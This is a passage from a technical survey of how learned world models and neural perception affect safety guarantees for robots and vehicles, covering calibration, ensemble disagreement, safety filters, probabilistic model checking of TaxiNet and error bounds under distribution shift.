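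On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the recalibrated agent matched or beat the leading method with half as much experience. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness in a model used for planning.

They also prove that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the same average value under any calibrated model as it has in reality. The proof requires the model to be calibrated on the states and actions that the policy itself produces, and calibration on a log of other behaviour is not enough, just as being safe on average did not make the delivery robot safe at night.

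During its cycle, the agent corrects such errors by trying the plans and seeing what happens. This works in a simulator, but on a busy road the first trial could kill someone.

### Does disagreement reveal the error?

Many engineers use disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics networks as a warning of prediction errors before the robot acts. If five networks predict different results for an action, the planner can avoid that action. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works fairly well for models that take direct measurements of a robot's body, such as joint angles and speeds. In those models, long rollouts that go wrong tend to become unstable, and disagreement rises with the error.

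Berger and colleagues tested whether the same holds for the recurrent models used in Dreamer, a popular family of systems that learn from images. They trained five models on each of four simulated tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, and gave each model an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar states, where the networks agreed most, and from unfamiliar ones, where they agreed least. They measured the error by decoding the robot's body position from each latent state and comparing it with the position that the same actions produced in the simulator.

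Errors accumulated in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. It started high in those from unfamiliar states but quickly fell to the same low level, even though the rollouts had diverged from reality.

Berger and colleagues' explanation is that rollouts drift towards the kinds of state common in training. For example, a rollout might show a robot running normally when it had fallen over in the simulator. All five networks learned from many examples of normal running, so they would agree about what happened next. Plots of the rollouts support this explanation, though the researchers describe this evidence as observation rather than a definitive finding.

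The drift also made rollouts systematically overestimate the reward the robot would earn, while one-step predictions from regularly updated states were accurate. In these tasks, the common states seem to have been ones where the robot was performing well.

Hansen and Wang report more encouraging results. They trained a newer kind of Dreamer model, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first is how much the predicted next state varies when the same model generates it repeatedly from different random noise. The second is how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and back. The third is how much a prediction changes while the model refines it.

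On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each of the three signals had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in absolute value. The sequences came from tasks in the training set, and some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty among the 200 tasks. The correlation also compares errors between sequences, whereas Berger and colleagues followed errors over time within a rollout. A signal can identify difficult sequences without rising as an error accumulates. A high rank correlation also does not show that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated, because dividing them all by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

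Some evidence suggests that the signals respond to unfamiliar tasks. On ten new tasks, the model's video predictions were initially worse than repeating the last frame, and the signal based on turning states into images and back averaged 3.9. Hansen and Wang then had the model choose actions expected to give high values of that signal and collected 50 trajectories per task. After further training on these and other trajectories, the signal's average fell to 1.1 and the predictions were better than repeating the last frame. Planning performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for a model without training on the new tasks and 0.36 after training on expert demonstrations.

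Errors were concentrated where the training data were sparse, so Hansen and Wang concluded that the errors are mainly a problem of data coverage. Results from the older Dreamer models are compatible with this conclusion. A rollout can go wrong where data are sparse, then drift to a region where data are plentiful and disagreement is low, so a planner that checks disagreement only at the end would miss the mistake.

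### Judging safety from forecast images

A robot can also use a world model to estimate the chance that it will soon be in danger. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) built safety predictors for a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole and a small physical car that steers by camera. Some predictors estimated future safety directly from recent images. Others forecast future images or latent states and passed them to another network, the evaluator, which judged whether they were safe.

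The raw probabilities were often poorly calibrated, especially over longer horizons. The table gives the ECE of a convolutional network that predicted safety directly, before and after post-hoc recalibration.

| System | Steps ahead | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Simulated racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Physical car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
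| Physical car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

Recalibration helped greatly, though less on the physical car. The calibration and test data were random splits of the same dataset, so these results do not show what would happen on a different track.

An evaluator trained on real images was accurate on other real images, but forecast images caused a further problem because both the prediction and the conversion back into pixels distort them. Mao and colleagues tested 500 strongly distorted forecasts for each system. The table shows the percentage of unsafe situations that the evaluator labelled safe.

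| System | Real images | Distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Physical car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The repair adapts the evaluator to each new image without a label. It makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the evaluator's probabilities over them. It then adjusts the evaluator's weights slightly to move that average closer to 0% or 100%. On a mixture of ordinary and distorted forecasts, this reduced the evaluator's rate of missed dangers from 23.5% to 4.4% for the racing car, but the rate for the cart and pole stayed at about 10%.

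Mao and colleagues describe the original problem as a loss of calibration, but these figures count wrong labels rather than test the probabilities. The repair could make calibration worse. If an evaluator correctly gives a type of scene a 60% chance of being safe, the repair will still push its estimate towards 100%. The study does not report how the repair changed the evaluator's ECE.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to bound the calibration error of their direct predictors. The bounds averaged about nine percentage points for the racing car, four for the cart and pole, and six for the physical car, and at least 96% of the measured errors fell within them. The bounds apply to averages over groups of similar predictions and rely on new trajectories coming from the same source as the calibration data. A margin of four points may be enough to decide when a car should slow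 down, but it is too wide to establish that a risk is below one in a thousand.

### Treating unfamiliar futures as unsafe

A safety filter checks the actions that a controller proposes and substitutes a backup action when danger is near. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use a world model to decide when to intervene. Their filter gives each latent state z a safety value V(z). Leaving out a discount factor that helps with training, the value satisfies

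V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)},

where ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure, such as a crash. A negative V(z) means that the robot will fail even if it takes the best available actions. In practice, the filter intervenes when the value falls below a small safety margin.

The value is only as reliable as the rollout it is computed from. In one example, a car was heading into a dangerous area that had never appeared in the world model's training data. The model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on that prediction would have let the car continue.

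Seo and colleagues therefore count an imagined step as a failure if an ensemble's predictions for it differ too much. They set the threshold by conformal prediction on trajectories held out from the training data. The filter then steers the robot away from unfamiliar futures just as it does from crashes.

In a test with a simulated car, this filter missed 5% of unsafe states. A version that checked only whether the predicted latent state was unusual missed 44%, because the world model tended to predict familiar-looking states in unfamiliar situations. Raising the first filter's threshold by 0.3 increased its share of missed unsafe states from 5% to 57%.

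In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

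The version based on total uncertainty had slightly fewer failures, but it also reacted to ordinary randomness and often stopped the arm from finishing. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 failed Jenga attempts on a real arm, the disagreement filter prevented more collapses than the filter that recognised only known failures.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, because the calibration data contain no examples of one. The method also assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unexpected disturbances or visual distractions.

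In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested the filter with such a disturbance. They trained a simulated car's world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The networks had learned from the same data, so their predictions of the car's speed were wrong in the same way.

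The alternative that Cao and Bansal propose compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. If recent errors have been large, the filter considers every latent state within a wider radius of the new prediction and uses the worst safety value it finds. An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets the radius by changing an allowed miss rate, a:

new a = old a + λ × (target miss rate − miss),

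where "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With a target of 20% and λ of 0.05, a miss lowers a by four percentage points, which tends to widen the radius, while a success raises it by one point. In the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

They also tested both filters on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received images ten steps late, the new filter rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed, twice as many as the best competing filter. But when the tomato was jerked out of the dustpan, the ensemble filter also had a high rescue rate. Ensemble disagreement seems to detect unusual actions more reliably than it detects changes that leave each image and action looking ordinary. In a simulated arm task with mismatched timing or delayed images,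 the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar.

The guarantee for the new filter is weak at the settings used on the real arm. On at least 75% of trajectories, the prediction error will exceed the radius in no more than 45% of the steps plus another 17 steps. Over 100 steps, or about seven seconds, that allows the error to exceed the radius in 62 steps. The guarantee also assumes that the trajectories resemble the calibration data, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal say that their method provides no formal guarantee of safety. Because the method reacts to errors that have already occurred, it can't warn a planner about a slippery road before the car reaches it.

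### Confidence for each patch of a video

Large video models have billions of parameters, so running several copies as an ensemble takes a lot of computation. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, a method that instead attaches a small network, called a probe, to a single model. The probe uses information from inside the model to estimate confidence in each small part of every predicted frame.

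For each part of the latent video, the probe outputs the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold. During training, comparing the prediction with the real recording shows whether it was. The probe learns by minimising the Brier score or cross-entropy, both proper scoring rules. In the most flexible version, users can change the threshold without retraining. C3 then converts the probabilities into a heat map, with low-confidence areas in red.

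Mei and colleagues tested three versions of C3 on held-out videos from Bridge, a collection of robot-arm recordings from 24 environments. They gave each version the first frame and the robot's actions, had it generate the rest of the video, and compared its confidence with how often its errors fell below the threshold. All three versions had a low average ECE.

The confidence estimates were less good at locating errors. Their correlation with error size was −0.37 for the version with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for the one with an adjustable threshold, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For a version that sorted errors into several ranges, the correlation was positive, so confidence tended to be higher where errors were larger. That correlation became −0.13 when the researchers excluded the ranges for the largest errors, for which the probe had few training examples.

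A low ECE is easier to achieve because most parts of a video hardly change. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ConfAL-WM* that errors often cluster around robot arms, the objects they handle, points of contact and hidden objects. *MEND* (2026) similarly describes errors as local and more concentrated as they grow. If such areas made up 2% of the patches, a probe could be overconfident by 50 percentage points on all of them and add only 0.01 to the overall ECE. Engineers could check for this by measuring calibration separately near the gripper, whose position they know in advance.

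Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot under unfamiliar conditions, ten for each of five changes: added background objects, altered lighting, a cluttered scene, new target objects, and items such as towels and soft toys attached to the gripper. In the examples they show, low-confidence areas appeared where the generated video went wrong, such as around an unfamiliar object as the arm approached it. Under unfamiliar lighting, confidence fell as the video deteriorated.

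Mei and colleagues conclude that C3 remains calibrated under these conditions, but the main paper supports this with heat maps and gives no ECE for the 50 trajectories. A heat map can show that the probe gives lower confidence to bad patches than to good ones, but not that its probabilities are right. They acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution. When Liu and colleagues used a similar probe with another video model and a new robot, they first trained it on 6,248 videos from the new setting, a quarter of those available.

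Even a calibrated probe would leave a gap in a safety case, because it estimates the chance of an error in the video, not the chance of harm. Getting a cup's colour wrong could be a large error with no effect on safety, while misplacing the cup by two centimetres could determine whether it lands on the table or the floor.

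## Neural perception inside a probabilistic model checker

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state. It calculates this from a list of the system's possible states and the probability of each transition between them, instead of estimating it from simulated runs. In guaranteed-safe AI it would serve as the verifier. It can't analyse a camera, the scene in front of it and a large neural network all at once, so researchers replace them with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake. The proof then depends on the network's measured error rates and not on its stated confidence, so overconfidence does no harm in itself. But the proof may not apply if the network's error rates in use differ from those in the table.

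### From counted mistakes to a chance of leaving the taxiway

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. It estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way the aircraft is pointing, using a photograph taken on board. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, or would turn more than 35 degrees away from the line.

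They divided positions into five bands (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and headings into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled photographs and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true state and a column for each answer. The matrix for headings looks like this:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
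| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. TaxiNet classifies a straight heading correctly 67.5% of the time, as left 30.4% of the time and as right 2.1% of the time. The probabilities for position come from a second matrix.

The rows group photographs by their true heading. The model checker needs this grouping because it tracks the aircraft's true state and must model what TaxiNet will report in that state, though the same grouping would be wrong for testing a forecaster's calibration. Grouping by true heading also means the table can stay valid if a new controller makes the aircraft drift left more often than it did in the photographs.

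The model checker, PRISM, starts with the aircraft centred and pointing straight. It computes the probability of every possible sequence of readings and moves, then adds up the sequences that end off the taxiway. Over three moves, nearly all the risk comes from one sequence. The aircraft first turns right when it should go straight, with a probability of 26.6%, usually because TaxiNet has mistaken a straight heading for a left one and the controller has tried to correct it. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. With a probability of 19.9%, it goes straight ahead instead of turning back, which takes it to the far right. With a probability of 17.2%, it goes straight ahead again and leaves the taxiway. The probability of the whole sequence is

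0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091,

or about 0.9%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check. It looks at the activity of neurons in TaxiNet's later layers for patterns that went with large errors on a separate set of 5,554 images. If a photograph fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. They plotted their results without printing the numbers, but working through their published code gives these probabilities:

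| Outcome | Three moves | Three moves, with check | Nine moves | Nine moves, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

The check roughly halves the risk. About 82% of the photographs passed it, and TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all the photographs. In the model, each failure of the check is independent of the last, so the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. In fog, one failure would probably follow another, so the system would abort more often than the model predicts, which is safer than aborting less often than predicted.

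The counts come from a finite sample, so the true error rates may differ from them. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a program called FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the final probability. FACT could analyse only three moves within a two-hour limit, and even then the team had to leave out every mistake that TaxiNet had not made in the test. For example, TaxiNet never mistook any of the 398 photographs from the far left for one from the right, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. But if the true rate were 0.75%, one test in twenty would still show no such mistakes. In the one case where FACT could include the unseen mistakes, the interval hardly changed.

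### A valid proof on a dark evening

The analysis assumes that the photographs are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and that TaxiNet's inputs in use will come from the same distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and call relaxing them challenging but important.

To see what the assumption can hide, suppose 1,000 of the 7,035 photographs with a straight heading were taken in poor light. The split below is invented, but its totals match the real row. The last column gives the chance of leaving the taxiway in nine moves if that light lasts the whole trip and the other error rates stay as measured.

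| Light | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Leaves the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (6,035 photographs) | 4,548 (75%) | 1,359 (23%) | 128 (2%) | 4.9% |
| Poor (1,000 photographs) | 200 (20%) | 780 (78%) | 20 (2%) | 33% |
| Both together | 4,748 (67%) | 2,139 (30%) | 148 (2%) | 7.1% |

If the safety specification allows a 10% chance of leaving the taxiway in nine moves, PRISM will find that the system meets it. This proof is valid, like the delivery robot's, but an aircraft that sets out on a dark evening has a 33% chance of leaving the taxiway.

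The 7.1% would be wrong even as an average over all trips. The model in effect chooses the lighting independently for each photograph, so a bad reading in the dark is usually followed by one in clear light that can correct it. On a real trip the darkness would last, and TaxiNet would keep making the same mistake. If one trip in seven took place in the dark, the average risk would be about 9%.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the real TaxiNet photographs into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91% of the bright photographs and 54% of the dark ones. The pooled accuracy was 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 71%, which is far from the accuracy in either group. In the dark photographs, TaxiNet also tended to report a left heading when the aircraft was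 centred and pointing straight. It made this mistake in 621 of them and read 499 correctly.

Watson and colleagues built a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition and calculated the risk over two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, and the table gives the highest risk compatible with that starting probability.

| Light in the two stretches | Highest chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far |
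|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled photographs throughout | 30.7% |

The pooled model overestimates the risk tenfold in bright light and greatly underestimates it in the dark. An airport that relied on this model might ban the system at noon, when it works fairly well, or accept it at dusk based on an inaccurate risk estimate.

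Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows in what order the conditions will occur. Suppose that, from any starting distribution in some allowed set, every kind of stretch has an error probability of at most ε and leaves an aircraft that is still on course within the same set. Then the risk over k stretches, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With an ε of 5%, the risk over ten stretches is at most 40%. The bound is safe but loose, and it covers only conditions for which an expert has supplied photographs.

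### Ranges instead of single probabilities

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval Markov decision process to give the model checker a range for each uncertain error rate. An ordinary Markov decision process lists states, actions and the probabilities of what follows each action, and it can leave some details open, such as a car's exact position within a one-metre cell. The interval version also lets each probability vary within a stated range. The model checker calculates the chance of staying safe under the most dangerous choice of everything left open, which gives a lower bound, and under the safest choice, which gives an upper bound.

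Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses an obstacle three times in a row. A miss rate of 10% gives a crash probability of 0.1%. If the miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the crash probability lies between 0.01% and 0.34%.

*DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool for building such models from data, describes the worst case as an adversary who may choose different probabilities each time the system returns to a state. The bound therefore holds even if the detector stays at the bad end of its range for a whole drive, whereas a bound based on a single average would not.

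Cleaveland and colleagues applied the method to a car approaching a stationary obstacle. A neural network looks for the obstacle in each camera image. If it detects the obstacle, the controller applies no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. If it detects nothing, the car doesn't brake.

They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and construct a range for the detection rate in each bin in two steps. The first step allows for sampling error. Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images taken from 30 to 35 metres away. The observed rate is 90%, and a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range around it. Because all the ranges have to be right at once, each needs a higher confidence level than the proof as a whole. With 40 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each range needs a confidence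 of 99.875%, and the range in this example would run from about 86% to 93%.

The second step allows for differences within the bin. The network might detect the obstacle 95% of the time at 30 metres and 85% of the time at 35 metres, and the range from 86% to 93% contains neither figure. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to the whole dataset, measure how much it changes within the bin, and widen the range by that amount at both ends. If the curve changes by 10 points, the range becomes 76% to 100%.

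Narrow bins hold fewer images, so sampling error widens their ranges, but wide bins need a larger allowance for differences within them.

Their theorem states that, with a confidence of at least 1 − α,

P_min(safe) ≤ P_true(safe) ≤ P_max(safe),

where P_min and P_max are the model checker's bounds, P_true is the real system's probability of staying safe, and α is the chance, chosen in advance, that some range misses its true average rate. The theorem has two conditions besides good data. The model of the car's motion and controller must include everything the real car can do, and the fitted curve must change within each bin by at least as much as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the second condition largely held in their experiments, and they leave a theoretical study of it to future work.

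### The braking tests

They first tested the method on an invented detector whose true detection rate they knew. Then they tested it with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 drives at a steady 6 metres per second, built the models, and compared the predicted ranges with the results of 500 more drives with automatic braking. Each braking drive started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second.

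The car crashed in 330 of the 500 test drives, so its true chance of staying safe was about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 38%. The braking system was poor, but it suited the experiment, which tested whether each model's predicted range contained the true figure.

| Model of the detector | Did the predicted range contain the true chance in CARLA? |
|---|---|
| Observed rates only | Never |
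| Sampling error only | Only with narrow bins |
| Confidence interval of the fitted curve | Not with narrow bins |
| Sampling error and differences within bins | With every bin width tested |

Using observed rates alone produced false guarantees, even though the rates came from a very large dataset. The fitted curve's confidence interval had worked almost perfectly for the invented detector, whose true detection rate followed a logistic curve, but it failed for YOLO11 because YOLO11's detection rate didn't follow one. The full method uses the same curve only to estimate how much the detection rate changes within a bin, so an imperfect fit matters less.

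The success also shows the benefit of recording error rates separately for each state. The test cars approached much faster than the cars that supplied the data, so they spent different amounts of time at each distance, but the predicted ranges still held.

The Clopper–Pearson method assumes independent images, but the roughly 4,300 images for each 5-metre stretch came from 500 data-gathering drives, with eight or nine from each drive. If YOLO11 tended to get all the images in a group right or wrong together, the sampling ranges should have been up to about three times as wide. The allowance for differences within bins may have made up for this in CARLA, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

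### Weather that the ranges miss

The ranges cover chance errors in the counts and changes in detection with distance. They can also cover a modest effect of weather. If drizzle lowers the detection rate at 30 to 35 metres from 90% to 80%, it is still within the example's range of 76% to 100%, so the proof holds for a whole drive in drizzle.

On a drive in dense fog, however, the detection rate can fall far outside the range. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 images in that bin show dense fog, and the network detects the obstacle in only 6 of them, or 30%. If it detects the obstacle in 894 of the other 980, the overall rate is still 90% and the range doesn't change.

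Collecting more data with the same mix of weather narrows the range of detection rates that the proof covers. With 100,000 images instead of 1,000, the sampling range shrinks from about 86–93% to 89.7–90.3% because the average is known more precisely, but the rate in fog is still 30%. The fitted curve doesn't help either, because it describes how detection changes with distance, not weather.

The theorem does not cover fog if the data contain none, or obstacles that are not in the data. YOLO11's detection rates for a red Prius in the CARLA simulator are weak evidence of how well it would detect a grey lorry, and weaker evidence of how well it would detect a child on a real road.

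### Checking the ranges in a new place

One response is to test whether an existing model still fits in a new environment before relying on it there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this by collecting data in the new environment and using Bayesian statistics to estimate the error rates. For each state, it calculates the probability that the new rates lie inside the existing model's ranges.

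In the main test, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The model checker had calculated that the agent would succeed at least 58% of the time. In four datasets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the median probability that the ranges still held was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large bias in the position estimates, it succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time. The 58% guarantee was therefore false in all ten, and the median probability that the ranges held was zero in each.

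The method therefore recognised large shifts. Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they could not say conclusively whether those environments still fitted the model. They used the median across states because some states had so little data that the lowest value would have been uninformative. This choice is risky, since nearly half of the states could have error rates outside their ranges without affecting the median. For a braking car, the few states just in front of the obstacle might be the ones that matter.

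### Using the ranges while the aircraft moves

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use ranges of error rates in a safety filter, which they call a shield. They apply it to TaxiNet, among other systems. The shield tracks how likely the aircraft is to be in each state given all the readings so far, instead of relying on the latest reading alone. Because the error rates are ranges, these probabilities are ranges too.

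For example, suppose the aircraft has a 40% to 60% chance of being in state A and is otherwise in state B. TaxiNet then gives a reading that it produces 70% to 90% of the time in state A and 20% to 40% of the time in state B. The lowest possible chance of being in state A is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and a similar calculation gives a highest chance of 87%. If turning left is safe only in state A, a shield that requires a 50% chance of safety will allow it, and one that requires 60% will not.

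In 200 simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps each, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures, this shield failed in 25.5% of runs, and a similar shield that used single error rates failed in 35.5%. When an adversary chose the most harmful fixed error rates within the ranges, the failure rates were 27% and 37.5%. However, the first shield was more cautious and more often blocked every action, leaving the aircraft stuck. This happened in 21.5% of the ordinary runs and 34.5% of the adversarial ones, compared with 15.5% and 14% for the shield that used single error rates.

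The formal guarantee is much weaker than a safety engineer would want. If the shield allows only actions with at least a 95% chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee also holds only if the true error rates lie inside the learned ranges. They note that using separate rates for each state protects against a change of controller, but not against a change in the rates themselves. Darkness changes the rates, so the ranges help only to the extent that they are wide enough to include the new rates.

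### Putting light and weather into the model

A more direct approach is to model how the conditions change the images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small network to generate what a car's camera would see, given the distance to an obstacle and a few physical quantities such as the lighting. A verifier then checks the car's behaviour for every combination of these quantities within set limits. The proof doesn't average over lighting, so good results on many bright images can't mask a failure in darkness within those limits.

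The researchers divided starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For colour images, the verifier proved 4,677 cells safe and found a crash in 3,498. Most of these crashes were unavoidable, because even full braking could not stop the car in time across an area of the grid equal to roughly 3,150 cells. The other 1,825 cells remained undecided, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them. The work had taken 550 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and they estimated that the full grid would take about 3,600 hours.

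The result depends on how accurate the generated images are. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, they scored 0.82 against images the network had not trained on, so they still differ from what the camera sees. An earlier image generator with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. The comparison images also came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. A car could therefore be proved safe at every light level within the limits and still crash at dusk, if real dusk looks different from the generated images.

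## What the cases imply for a guarantee computed from a learned world model

If a world model is wrong about some regime, the harm to the guarantee depends on how much time the system's policy spends there. Data collected under an earlier policy can't show how much time that will be, because a new policy can enter regimes the earlier one seldom did.

### How a new policy multiplies an old error

Consider a delivery robot like the earlier one, whose world model predicts a 0.1% chance of failure at every step, the average rate in its log. All the logged failures happened in unlit yards, which account for 1% of the steps, so the true rate is 10% there and zero elsewhere.

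A new policy saves time by cutting through yards and spends 20% of its steps in them. Its true failure rate is 20% of 10%, or 2% per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%.

The verifier has only the model's risk estimate, which is 0.1% everywhere, so it calculates 1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 4.9% for every policy.

| Share of steps in unlit yards | True failure rate per step | True risk over 50 steps | Risk the verifier calculates |
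|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the log | 0.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 22% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 2% | 64% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 99.5% | 4.9% |

There is a general limit on how bad this can get. Let w(x) be how many times more often the new policy meets situation x than the log does. In the example, w is 20 in unlit yards and about 0.8 elsewhere. If each situation is as dangerous as it was in the log, and w never exceeds some number k, then

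failure rate under the new policy ≤ k × p,

where p is the failure rate in the log. With k = 20 and p = 0.1%, the limit is 2%, which is the true rate, so the example is a worst case. Engineers can use this limit without knowing which regime is dangerous, as long as they know how far the policy departs from the log. It gives no protection in situations that are missing from the log.

A policy can run into this problem without being reckless. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that trains mainly in one corridor and then finds that a rarely used shortcut would be faster. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the forklifts that use it never appeared in the model's training data. A planner that searches for low predicted risk, like the one that sent the soup across the wet floor, would be even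 more likely to choose plans whose risk the model underestimates.

The 64% failure rate applies if the robot moves in and out of yards at random. If instead one trip in five takes place entirely in yards, 99.5% of those trips fail and the others never do, so the average failure rate is 20%. That is still four times the verifier's figure.

The common practice of multiplying the failure rates of backup components can also understate the risk when failures are concentrated in one regime. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard rule that two components with failure rates of at most 1/n have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n² if they fail independently. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 0.1% of obstacles. The rule then gives a joint miss rate of one in a million. But if all the misses happen in fog, and 1% of obstacles appear in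 fog, each sensor misses 10% of those. Even if the sensors fail independently within the fog, both miss 1% of foggy obstacles, or one obstacle in 10,000 overall. The true risk is a hundred times the calculated one, although both sensors' average failure rates were correct.

### The error rate that the proof needs

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that world models will contain errors, and they show in a footnote how to allow for them. Suppose engineers have reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a verifier proves that a policy is safe according to the model, they should believe that it will be safe in reality with probability at least

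(1 − ε)^n.

The argument is sound, but ε has to be the error rate under the policy that the verifier is checking. A simpler version of the robot's model might predict "no failure" at every step. It would be wrong on 0.1% of the steps in the log, and using that figure for ε gives a 95% chance of 50 safe steps. Under the new policy it would be wrong on 2% of steps, so the true chance is 36%. The footnote's bound holds if ε is 2%, but a test on logged data gives 0.1%, and the bound fails with that value.

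When a model predicts probabilities, its error can be measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the predicted and true probability of any set of outcomes. For the original robot, this distance is 9.9 percentage points in yards (10% minus 0.1%) and 0.1 points elsewhere. The average is 0.2 points over the log and 2.06 points under the new policy. The true risk over n steps is at most the verifier's figure plus 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the average distance. Using the log's average gives a limit of 14%, which is false because the actual risk is 64%. Using the new policy's average gives a limit of 70%, which is correct and not far above the actual risk.

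The bound also weakens quickly over time. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of 10,000 safe steps requires an ε of about one in a million. None of the earlier cases included evidence that a network's errors were that small.

### Answers to model error, and doubts about them

Under the position paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues propose several ways to do this. Engineers can use a distribution over many world models instead of a single one, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the models disagree. They can represent people, and other systems too complex to predict, by a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and require the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. They can also check for signs of model inaccuracy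 during operation and hand control to a trusted backup system if any appear.

They also propose that human experts audit causal models that AI may have helped write. An auditor reading a list of causes can notice that lighting is missing, which no one could see by inspecting a neural network's weights. The audit helps less with numbers. An expert may well suspect that dark yards are dangerous, but only data can show whether the failure rate there is 1% or 10%.

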